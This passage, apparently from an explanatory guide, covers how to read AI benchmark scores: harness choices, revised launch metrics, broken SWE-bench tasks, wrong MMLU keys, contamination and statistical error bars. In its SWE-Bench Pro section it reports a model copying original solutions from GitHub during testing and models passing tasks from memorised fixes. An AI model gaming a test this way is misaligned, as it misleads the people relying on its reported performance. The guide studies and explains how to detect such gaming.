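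By November, the choice of harness also affected which model came first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, reaching the maximum with an adapter that lets it use its developer's features. Fable 5.2 has no adapter score, so we don't know whether it would tie Astra under those conditions or how far behind it would be.

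### OpenAI's revised metrics

Even a single developer's launch post can contain conflicting findings if its numbers change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra post. OpenAI had published it shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrawn it and put it back later that afternoon. Five metrics had changed by then, and OpenAI continued to edit some of them. The last column below comes from a later version of OpenAI's post:

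| Metric | Model | First version | Republished | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
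| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The largest revision lowered Fable 5.1's mathematics score by almost ten points, which made Astra look better against a rival. The next largest raised the security score of OpenAI's older model, Sol. OpenAI later reversed both. The lasting changes were all below two points, and those on the health benchmark favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the models' available performance. This explanation could account for the lasting changes, but not easily for the drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score.

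OpenAI told Forlini that it restored Sol's 5.5% on the security test because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Its footnote in the later version calls the 5.5% an artefact of the 300-turn limit, which customers using maximum effort would not face. Both explanations may be true, but the first suggests that 11.5% is too high for what customers get, and the second that 5.5% is too low.

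A change of test setting can look like an improvement. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave more than 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from one row to the other. The published post does say that the scores are "the maximum at any effort".

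Outside experts judged the revisions differently. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. They added that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination test did not state how many questions it had. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on evaluation, was not surprised by late changes, since the model version, settings and marking are often still changing just before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a company corrected an error or chose more favourable conditions.

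### A common interface or the developer's own setup

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 is partly about what a benchmark should measure. ARC Prize uses its standard harness, the software around the model, to compare models when they all get the same minimal help. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If each developer supplied its own harness, a higher score could come from a better harness, and readers could not compare the models themselves.

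OpenAI objects that a minimal harness can hold a model back in ways its users never experience. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long conversation and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. It therefore recommends testing them with the same settings. OpenAI benefits from this recommendation, but it is right that customers who use those features will get the performance measured with them.

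Testing models through the same interface can still put one at a disadvantage if the interface lacks a feature that it depends on and another model does not. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already offered by Claude's interface. A developer's test setup may also differ from some customers' setups. OpenAI warns that its tests ran in a research environment or through its API, and that the production version of ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

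According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a developer offers to all API users. He acknowledged that different settings for different developers create a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately.

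It is best to report both scores. The standard harness shows which model does better with the same limited support, while the adapter shows what a customer can get from one model with its developer's memory features switched on. A company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's API with those features should look at the 99.9%. If the company's own software will discard the reasoning after each step, the 62.7% is more relevant. Neither score predicts performance on work that differs greatly from puzzle games.

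### When only two end results exist

ARC Prize tested twelve combinations of harness and effort, but readers usually have only two results from setups that differ in several ways, as with OpenAI's o3 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. If both tests used the same model and questions, readers can infer that the gap came from chance and the differences in test conditions, but not how much each difference contributed or whether they all pushed the score in the same direction.

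A test setting that falls between two others can produce a score outside their range. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning and 62.7% at maximum effort, but at low effort it scored 17.5%, lower than both. A company whose setup falls between two published ones should therefore not average their scores to forecast its own.

If the harness did not supply the solutions, the higher score shows that the model can do the task with suitable support. A lower score from a more restrictive harness does not refute this, but it shows that the ability may disappear without that support.

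Knowing how a harness works can also rule out some explanations. In the invented medical dispute, if each of the 200 questions is answered in a single request, memory between steps cannot explain why one team got 86% and the other 71%. The reasoning setting, web search, the wording of the prompt and the way answers were collected could still explain the difference. Another run that changed only the reasoning setting would show its effect under the other team's conditions. If nobody can do that run, the reader should leave the cause open and give more weight to the test whose conditions are closer to the intended use.

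## Faulty questions, wrong answer keys and leaked answers

A test run under ideal conditions still gives a misleading score if its questions are faulty. But when two teams use the same questions and answer key, the faults affect both scores in much the same way. In the invented medical dispute, a wrong key could not explain why one team got 86% and the other 71% unless one team had corrected it. Faults matter more when two reports use different benchmarks or different versions of the same benchmark, when only one of the models has seen the answers, or when a reader takes a score as a direct measure of ability.

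### How each fault moves the score

Coding benchmarks can have most of these faults because they mark a model's work with automatic tests hidden from the model. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the change programmers originally made to fix each bug, so other fixes that work just as well can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the prompt, so a working fix with a differently named function fails. In another task, the prompt describes one problem with a mathematical function, but the tests check the fixes for three. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a misleading prompt that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. All of these faults lower the score because correct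 work counts as a failure.

Weak tests raise the score by passing incomplete work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add a cache, which stores data that a program will need again. The tests covered only error handling, so they passed a cache that never stored anything. Contamination and prompts that give away part of the solution also raise the score.

Question-and-answer benchmarks have similar faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) lists ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and marking errors, such as when a program rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". These faults usually lower a good model's score, but a wrong key rewards a model that makes the same mistake or has memorised the key.

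Faulty questions and leaked answers can also reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name that the question doesn't state, a model that saw the original fix in training has an advantage over an equally able one that did not.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about how the fix was written. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the prompt left out, and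 the other 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were more likely to be faulty than the rest because OpenAI chose ones that o3 did not solve consistently. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most correct work. They could still have tests that accept incorrect work, because such tests make a task easier to pass and so keep it out of the audit.

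*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's prompt and tests and judged whether any reasonable correct fix would fail. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. The pair caught 89% of the tasks that earlier evidence had shown to be faulty and wrongly flagged 4% of those shown to be sound. The 23% is higher than OpenAI's 16% partly because one rejected fix is enough for a flag. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

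To see how much strict tests lower scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then re-marked 2,186 failed answers from the 30 best submissions, and 61% passed. But looser tests also let wrong answers through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed answers passed. Counting every newly passing answer as correct would raise a submission's score by up to 12 percentage points, so the true loss from strict tests is probably smaller.

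Weak tests can make scores too high by accepting wrong answers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project called SWE-ABS that strengthened the Verified tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 answers that had previously passed, or about 20%. Some of these rejections may be mistaken, since the project's first attempt produced overly strict tests for 53 tasks, which it then revised or removed. A published score on Verified can therefore contain errors in both directions, and these may not cancel out.

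OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the fixes. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns to see what they could recall. When the results looked like strong evidence of contamination, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the fix down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it.

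These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks or fixes, but OpenAI does not report how many, or how many points this added. Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, argues that training on public data does not make such benchmarks invalid, because models score about 0% when a benchmark is new. This is a good argument that exposure to public code is not enough on its own for a high score. Later models could still have gained from exposure, because they may remember more of what they read and be better at using it.

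### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, these are shares of the whole public benchmark, although they leave out any faulty tasks the filter missed.

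Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, responded in October 2026 with a revised version made with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues, who describe the revision, do not dispute OpenAI's estimate. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, changing far more than OpenAI had called broken. When they rewrote a prompt to fix a flagged fault, an engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

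Other teams have audited the same 731 tasks by different standards. For instance, *SWEPatchTest* (2026, appendix) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests and kept only tasks that scored at least 80 out of 100.

| Audit | What counts as a fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | The task is broken | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | The task is broken | 249 (34%) |
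| Aggarwal and Hu | The tests would reject a reasonable fix | 258 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | The tests score below 80 for quality | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues | The task needed its own repair or removal | 480 (66%) |

The last figure counts any change to a task's own files. For 228 of the 480 tasks, the main repair was to the marking software or the test environment, and another 15 repairs only reworded the prompt or added detail without correcting a fault. So a report that 30% of the tasks are broken and a report that 66% needed changes can both be accurate.

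Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, while the best score OpenAI cites for the old version is 80.3%, but part of that gap comes from the repairs.

### A score above the ceiling

"Broken" cannot mean "impossible". If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, yet the best scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% were broken, or about 219 tasks, 512 were sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 75 broken ones. That minimum is 56 with the agent-assisted count of 200 broken tasks, and 105 with the engineers' count of 249.

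Weak tests could explain some of the excess, since OpenAI counts a task as broken if an incomplete solution can pass, but there are too few such tasks to explain all of it. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, about 30 tasks. If the other 170 broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 76.7%. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, which gives a maximum of 75.4%. Both maximums are below 80.3%.

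The model may also have known the answers or looked them up. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the original solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also cite a repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Neither figure necessarily applies to the model that scored 80.3%, but copying on this scale could explain the entire excess.

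Finally, a model can pass some broken tasks without having seen a leaked answer. An overly strict test rejects some correct solutions, but a model may happen to choose the one it accepts, or infer the expected choice from the surrounding code. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved on average 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose prompts they had repaired. Despite the faulty prompts, nine of these tasks had been solved by at least one of the model setups they had tried on the old version, while the other 18 had been solved by none.

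All three explanations are probably part of the answer, and further tests could show how much each contributes:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | Mark the passing answers again with stronger, carefully checked tests | Many passes on broken tasks become failures |
| Copied answers | Repeat the tasks without internet access or the code's later history | The passes disappear |
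| Memorised answers | Ask for the unstated details without showing the model the code | The model still supplies them |
| Passable tasks | Ask for the same details with and without the code | The model supplies them only when it can see the code |

Aggarwal and Hu propose the comparison with and without the code, and suggest repeating it on models released at different times. An easier first step would be to use task-level results to check which of the broken tasks the best model passed. But OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks in either audit, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

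A model that scored 80.3% could have many undeserved passes, many undeserved failures, or both. Until someone separates these effects, subtracting the broken 30% from the benchmark does not give a corrected score.

### Wrong keys near the top of the scale

Wrong keys are rarer in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, but they still affect how people should read the highest scores. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study, published on 1 December, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder put 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of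 the 63.

One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is correct because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports.

The 63 wrong keys are 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all 5,406. They matter more when a model's score is high. A model that scores 70% has about 1,622 answers marked wrong, and at most 4% of those can come from the 61 questions where the models were right and the key was wrong. A model that scores 98% has only about 108 answers marked wrong. If it gave the answer those models shared on each of the 61 questions, wrong keys caused more than half of its recorded errors.

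When comparing models, wrong keys on this scale also cannot explain a gap between 70% and 85%, but they could explain one between 98% and 99% if they affected the two models differently. All twelve models in the study gave the same answers to the questions whose keys Yue and Vance found to be wrong, so correcting those keys would move the models' scores almost equally and leave their order unchanged. Errors that could change the order are on questions where the models disagree, which this method does not cover.

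The method also misses many errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had already introduced MMLU-Redux, an expert-checked version of part of the benchmark. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of those keys, so the method would have missed 60% of the known errors. Adding the 29 new errors that Yue and Vance found brings the total to at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. If the method also missed 60% of the errors outside MMLU-Redux, the total would be nearer 3%.

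Other benchmarks have more errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 incorrect or physically impossible reference answers among 99 closely reviewed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 questions, most of which had divided the leading models or been answered wrongly by all twelve models tested. After a second review, 125 questions remained flagged. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged except for breaking a tie between two models. Clinicians have not yet confirmed the flags, but an effect of this size is far too small to explain a gap of fifteen points.

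Experts can also disagree about what is wrong with a question. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students examined 250 rejected answers and attributed each rejection to a fault in the benchmark, the marking or the model. When two students reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review resolved the disagreement. Checking only rejected answers also biases the corrected score upwards, because it misses wrong answers that were marked correct.

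### Detecting contamination

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model reproducing a benchmark's text or answers, as in OpenAI's audit. A long exact quotation or a set of line numbers is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A short, obvious fix is weaker evidence, because a capable programmer might write the same one, and the questioner may have hinted at it. A model's failure to reproduce anything is only weak evidence against contamination, since training on a question can help a model that cannot quote it. OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no complete fix reproduced word for word. This makes heavy memorisation less likely but does not rule it out.

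Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions that resemble its training data with its scores on questions that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar questions on two coding benchmarks. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would common kinds of problem being easier. Researchers also need to know what is in the training data, which the developers of leading models seldom publish.

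LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training. A sudden drop at the training date suggests contamination, especially if models trained later show no drop at the same point. A gradual decline may only mean that newer problems are harder. Testers can also reword old questions without changing their meaning. If the new version is no harder to understand, a large fall in the score suggests that the model had memorised the original wording.

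Wrong answer keys can also help detect memorisation. A model that repeatedly picks the key's wrong answers, when other strong models pick the right ones, may have memorised the key. On the 63 questions with wrong keys in Yue and Vance's study, none of the twelve models picked the key's answer, although MMLU had been public for years. The models were therefore not simply reciting the key on those questions. This is only weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark, because the study selected questions on which every model disagreed with the key.

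Testers need different checks for models that look up answers during a test. Epoch AI blocks network access and removes the part of the code's history that contains the human fix. Dan and colleagues take similar precautions, which they say stop a model from retrieving answers during the test but not from memorising them during training. Testers can find further cases of lookup by reading the logs.

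Developers run their own checks but may publish only a warning. Ganhotra quotes a footnote to the Claude Opus 4.7 release stating that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in three versions of SWE-bench. Without the size of the subset and the score on the remaining problems, readers cannot tell whether the flagged problems changed the score by a fraction of a point or by ten points.

If the two medical teams tested the same model snapshot on the same 200 questions, any leak of those questions into the training data would have affected both scores, so it could not by itself explain the fifteen-point gap. Leaked answers are a plausible explanation if the 86% came from published questions and the 71% from new ones of similar difficulty, or if only the first team let the model search the web.

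## Sample size and differences due to chance

Even if both medical teams test the same snapshot under the same conditions, and every question is sound, they will seldom get exactly the same score, because chance affects a test in two ways. The benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and the model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

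*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts long-established statistical methods for sampling error to language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool, so the score estimates how well the model would do on the whole pool.

### Two sources of chance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls chance variation in a score "data noise" when it comes from the choice of questions and "prediction noise" when it comes from the model's answers to them. Two imaginary models that each score about 80% show the difference. The first has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, so its score can vary between runs on the same questions. The second always answers the same 80% of the question pool correctly and fails the rest, so its score changes only if a new set of questions contains more or fewer of the ones it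 fails.

Only prediction noise affects whether the same test would give the same score again. Judging whether the model is this good in general also requires accounting for data noise. Data noise is irrelevant only when the goal is to answer the test's particular questions, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are all public.

The total variance is the sum of data noise and prediction noise. If pᵢ is the model's chance of answering question i correctly, data noise is the variance of pᵢ across questions, and prediction noise is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). In one of Miller's examples, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the total variance. Asking every question twice and averaging the results removes a third of the total, and asking six times removes five-ninths. No number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds, because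 the data noise remains.

Testers sometimes lower the temperature to make a model's answers more consistent. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Reruns that agree closely at a low temperature therefore don't make the score a better measure of general ability.

### The standard error of one score

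If a model answers n questions once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula covers both kinds of noise. For a score of 80% on 30 questions, it gives √(0.8 × 0.2/30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. For 80% on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, it gives 2.8 points. Testers usually report a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If they repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's true score. For a score of 80%, the interval runs from 66% to 94% with 30 questions and from 74% to 86% with 198. To halve the standard error, a team needs four times as many questions.

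The formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake.

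Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. For a perfect score on n questions, its lower end is n/(n + 3.84), so 30 right answers out of 30 are compatible with a true score as low as 89%. For 24 out of 30, the interval runs from 63% to 90%.

### The error of a difference

When two tests are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

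√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

With 200 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points for the 86% score and 3.2 points for the 71% score, which makes it 4.0 points for the difference between them. The 15-point gap is 3.7 times that standard error. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by luck 5% of the time. Luck alone would produce a gap as large as this one in about 1 of every 5,000 pairs of tests, so something else almost certainly differed between the teams.

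The true standard error is probably even smaller than 4.0 points, because both teams tested the same model on the same questions. A hard question is hard for both, so prediction noise is the only kind that can make their scores differ, and data noise drops out. Prediction noise would be almost zero if the model always succeeded on some questions and always failed on others.

A shorter test could change the conclusion. If each team had asked only 30 questions, and the model had answered 26 correctly for one and 21 for the other, the gap would be 17 points, with a standard error of about 10 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

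### Comparing two models question by question

Using the same questions also helps when the teams want to compare two different models. Suppose model A answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and model B 148, or 80% and 74%. The formula for independent tests gives a standard error of 4.2 points, so the 6-point difference is not significant. The item-level results might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
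|---|---|---|
| A right | 142 | 18 |
| A wrong | 6 | 34 |

The models differ on only 24 questions, and A wins 18 of them. The other 176 questions contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the number of questions that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives √(24 − 0.72)/200, or 2.4 points. The same 6-point lead is now 2.5 standard errors and would seldom arise by luck.

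The paired comparison is more precise because the models tend to fail the same questions, and that shared difficulty cancels out. If A's successes were independent of B's, only A would be right on about 42 questions and only B on about 30. The paired formula would then give 4.2 points, no more precise than comparing the averages.

Wang gives typical figures for how large a difference in scores must be to be significant on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, for a model that solves half of them. The difference must be about 11 points if only the two models' averages are compared, or 8 points in a paired comparison, which compares the models problem by problem. If the testers also average many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. But a paired comparison requires both models' results on each problem, and most reports give only the overall scores.

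### Many variants of a few questions

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. A medical test might have 200 questions made by writing ten variants of each of 20 patient cases, changing the patient's age or the wording. If the model misunderstands a case, it will probably fail most of its variants. The test then provides more information than 20 independent questions would, but much less than 200 would.

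Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r is 0, the variants are as informative as separate questions. If r is 1, the model gets all variants of a case right or all of them wrong, so nine of the ten add no information.

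With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 200/5.5 = 36 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by √5.5, or about 2.3, which raises it from 3.2 to 7.5 points for the score of 71%. If the two medical teams had each written their own 20 cases, the standard error of their difference would be about 9.5 points, and chance could easily explain the 15-point gap. If they used the same cases, the difficulty of each case would affect both scores, and the grouping would matter much less.

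*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

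The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7. The standard error should therefore grow by a factor of 2.8, the square root of 7.7. Ignoring the grouping by template gives a standard error of about 3.4 points, and multiplying this by 2.8 gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The 2.7 is lower than 3.4 because Qiu sampled many of the templates in a limited pool, which leaves less to chance. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time.

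Some groups matter less. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve software projects, but Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. In Miller's data, the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on the reading test RACE-H, but 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, another reading test, because DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

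A reader should therefore look for the number of separate cases, passages or templates as well as the number of questions. Kaplan asked 30 questions about a model's self-interest in six wordings each, but treated the questions, not the 180 prompts, as the independent units. If a report doesn't give r, a reader can calculate the standard error for several plausible values or estimate r from other models' results on the same benchmark. Qiu could predict the typical effect for the remaining SWE-bench submissions from ten earlier ones, although individual submissions varied.

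### When a language model marks the answers

A language model that marks the answers adds errors of its own. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared the usual standard errors with ones that also allow for the choice of marking model, the wording of the prompt and the temperature. The usual ones were 40% to 60% too small. According to Messing, the gap grows as tasks become more subjective and complex.

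In the safety test, three models judged whether each of 141 responses was safe. The choice of judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, disagreements about particular responses for another 17%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%.

Adding questions does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge or prompt. A judge that is stricter than others will be just as strict on 2,000 answers as on 100. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. When one language model with one prompt replaced the voters, its 95% intervals were about right for 100 comparisons. For 2,000 comparisons, the intervals were much narrower, and fewer than 80% of them contained the average result across all the judges and prompts.

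Messing's 40–60% does not apply to every benchmark. On MMLU, which is scored against an answer key, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 91% to 93% of the time, a much smaller problem.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, show how much a score can vary when a language model does part of the marking. They tested the same model 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tasks that require outside tools, using the same 95 tasks and settings each time. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

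The model could approach a task differently on each run. A second language model then wrote a new list of requirements for the task and judged whether the first had met them, so the standard could also change. The 23 scores combine both sources of variation, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Testers could separate the two by saving one set of attempts and having the second model mark it repeatedly.

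If scores had varied only because of independent luck on each task, the standard deviation would have been at most about 4.7 points, the value of √(p(1 − p)/n) for this test, and lower if some tasks were consistently easy or hard. The observed 5.4 points suggests that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

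If two teams each ran this test once, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 5.4 × √2, or 7.6 points. About one pair of teams in twenty would differ by 15 points or more, as the two medical reports did, even though nothing had changed between the tests. A reader therefore needs to know how each team marked the answers before ruling out chance.

Averaging the 23 runs reduces the prediction noise to about 1.1 points, but the 69.4% is a less precise estimate of the model's general ability than that, because it comes from only 95 tasks. More runs also can't correct a consistent marking error, and human experts disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of the 95 tasks.

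### Estimating an error bar that a report leaves out

A reader who knows only the score and the number of questions can still calculate a standard error. If the number of questions is missing, the benchmark's own documentation usually gives it. For a quick check, 50/√n is the largest possible standard error in percentage points for independent questions. With 100 questions that is 5 points, and with 400 it is 2.5. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

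- The team used all n questions, and each answer counted as simply right or wrong.
- The questions are independent. If they come in groups, the reader should multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect.
- The model answered each question once. If the score averages several runs, the formula overstates the error. The reader should still use the number of questions for n, not the total number of answers.
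- The marking was reliable, and the team did not pick the published score from several runs.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this approach to nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, taken from Meta's report on Llama 3. He ranked the models and tested whether each scored significantly higher than the next one down. Three of the eight gaps were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

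That lead is about 2.2 standard errors, so it would have been significant as a single comparison. But ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons, and if all the models were equally good, about two of the 36 would seem significant by chance. Chandrahas therefore required stronger evidence for each. With only the scores, Chandrahas could not make a paired comparison, which might have shown that more of the gaps were real.

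Wang found that when two models each answer the same questions once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is, on many benchmarks, about the same as that of a single score. For two models that score around 80% on 198 questions, it is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from the formula for independent tests. The rule comes from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, but it has exceptions, so 4.0 is the safer figure when a decision depends on the result.

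If a report does give an error bar, the reader should check which kinds of chance it covers. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line, bases its intervals only on reruns of the same 89 tasks, so they leave out data noise. By those intervals, 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models clearly differed. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

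### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A small test can easily miss a large difference. Suppose model A gets 24 of 30 questions right (80%) and model B gets 21 of another 30 right (70%). The standard error of the difference is 11 points, so the 10-point gap is not statistically significant. But this does not show that the models perform equally well, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from B being 12 points better to A being 32 points better.

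The smallest difference that a test would probably have detected is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. A result must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and a true difference larger than that by another 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding it. For two models that score around 80% on separate sets of questions, the values are:

| Questions per model | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable difference |
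|---|---|---|
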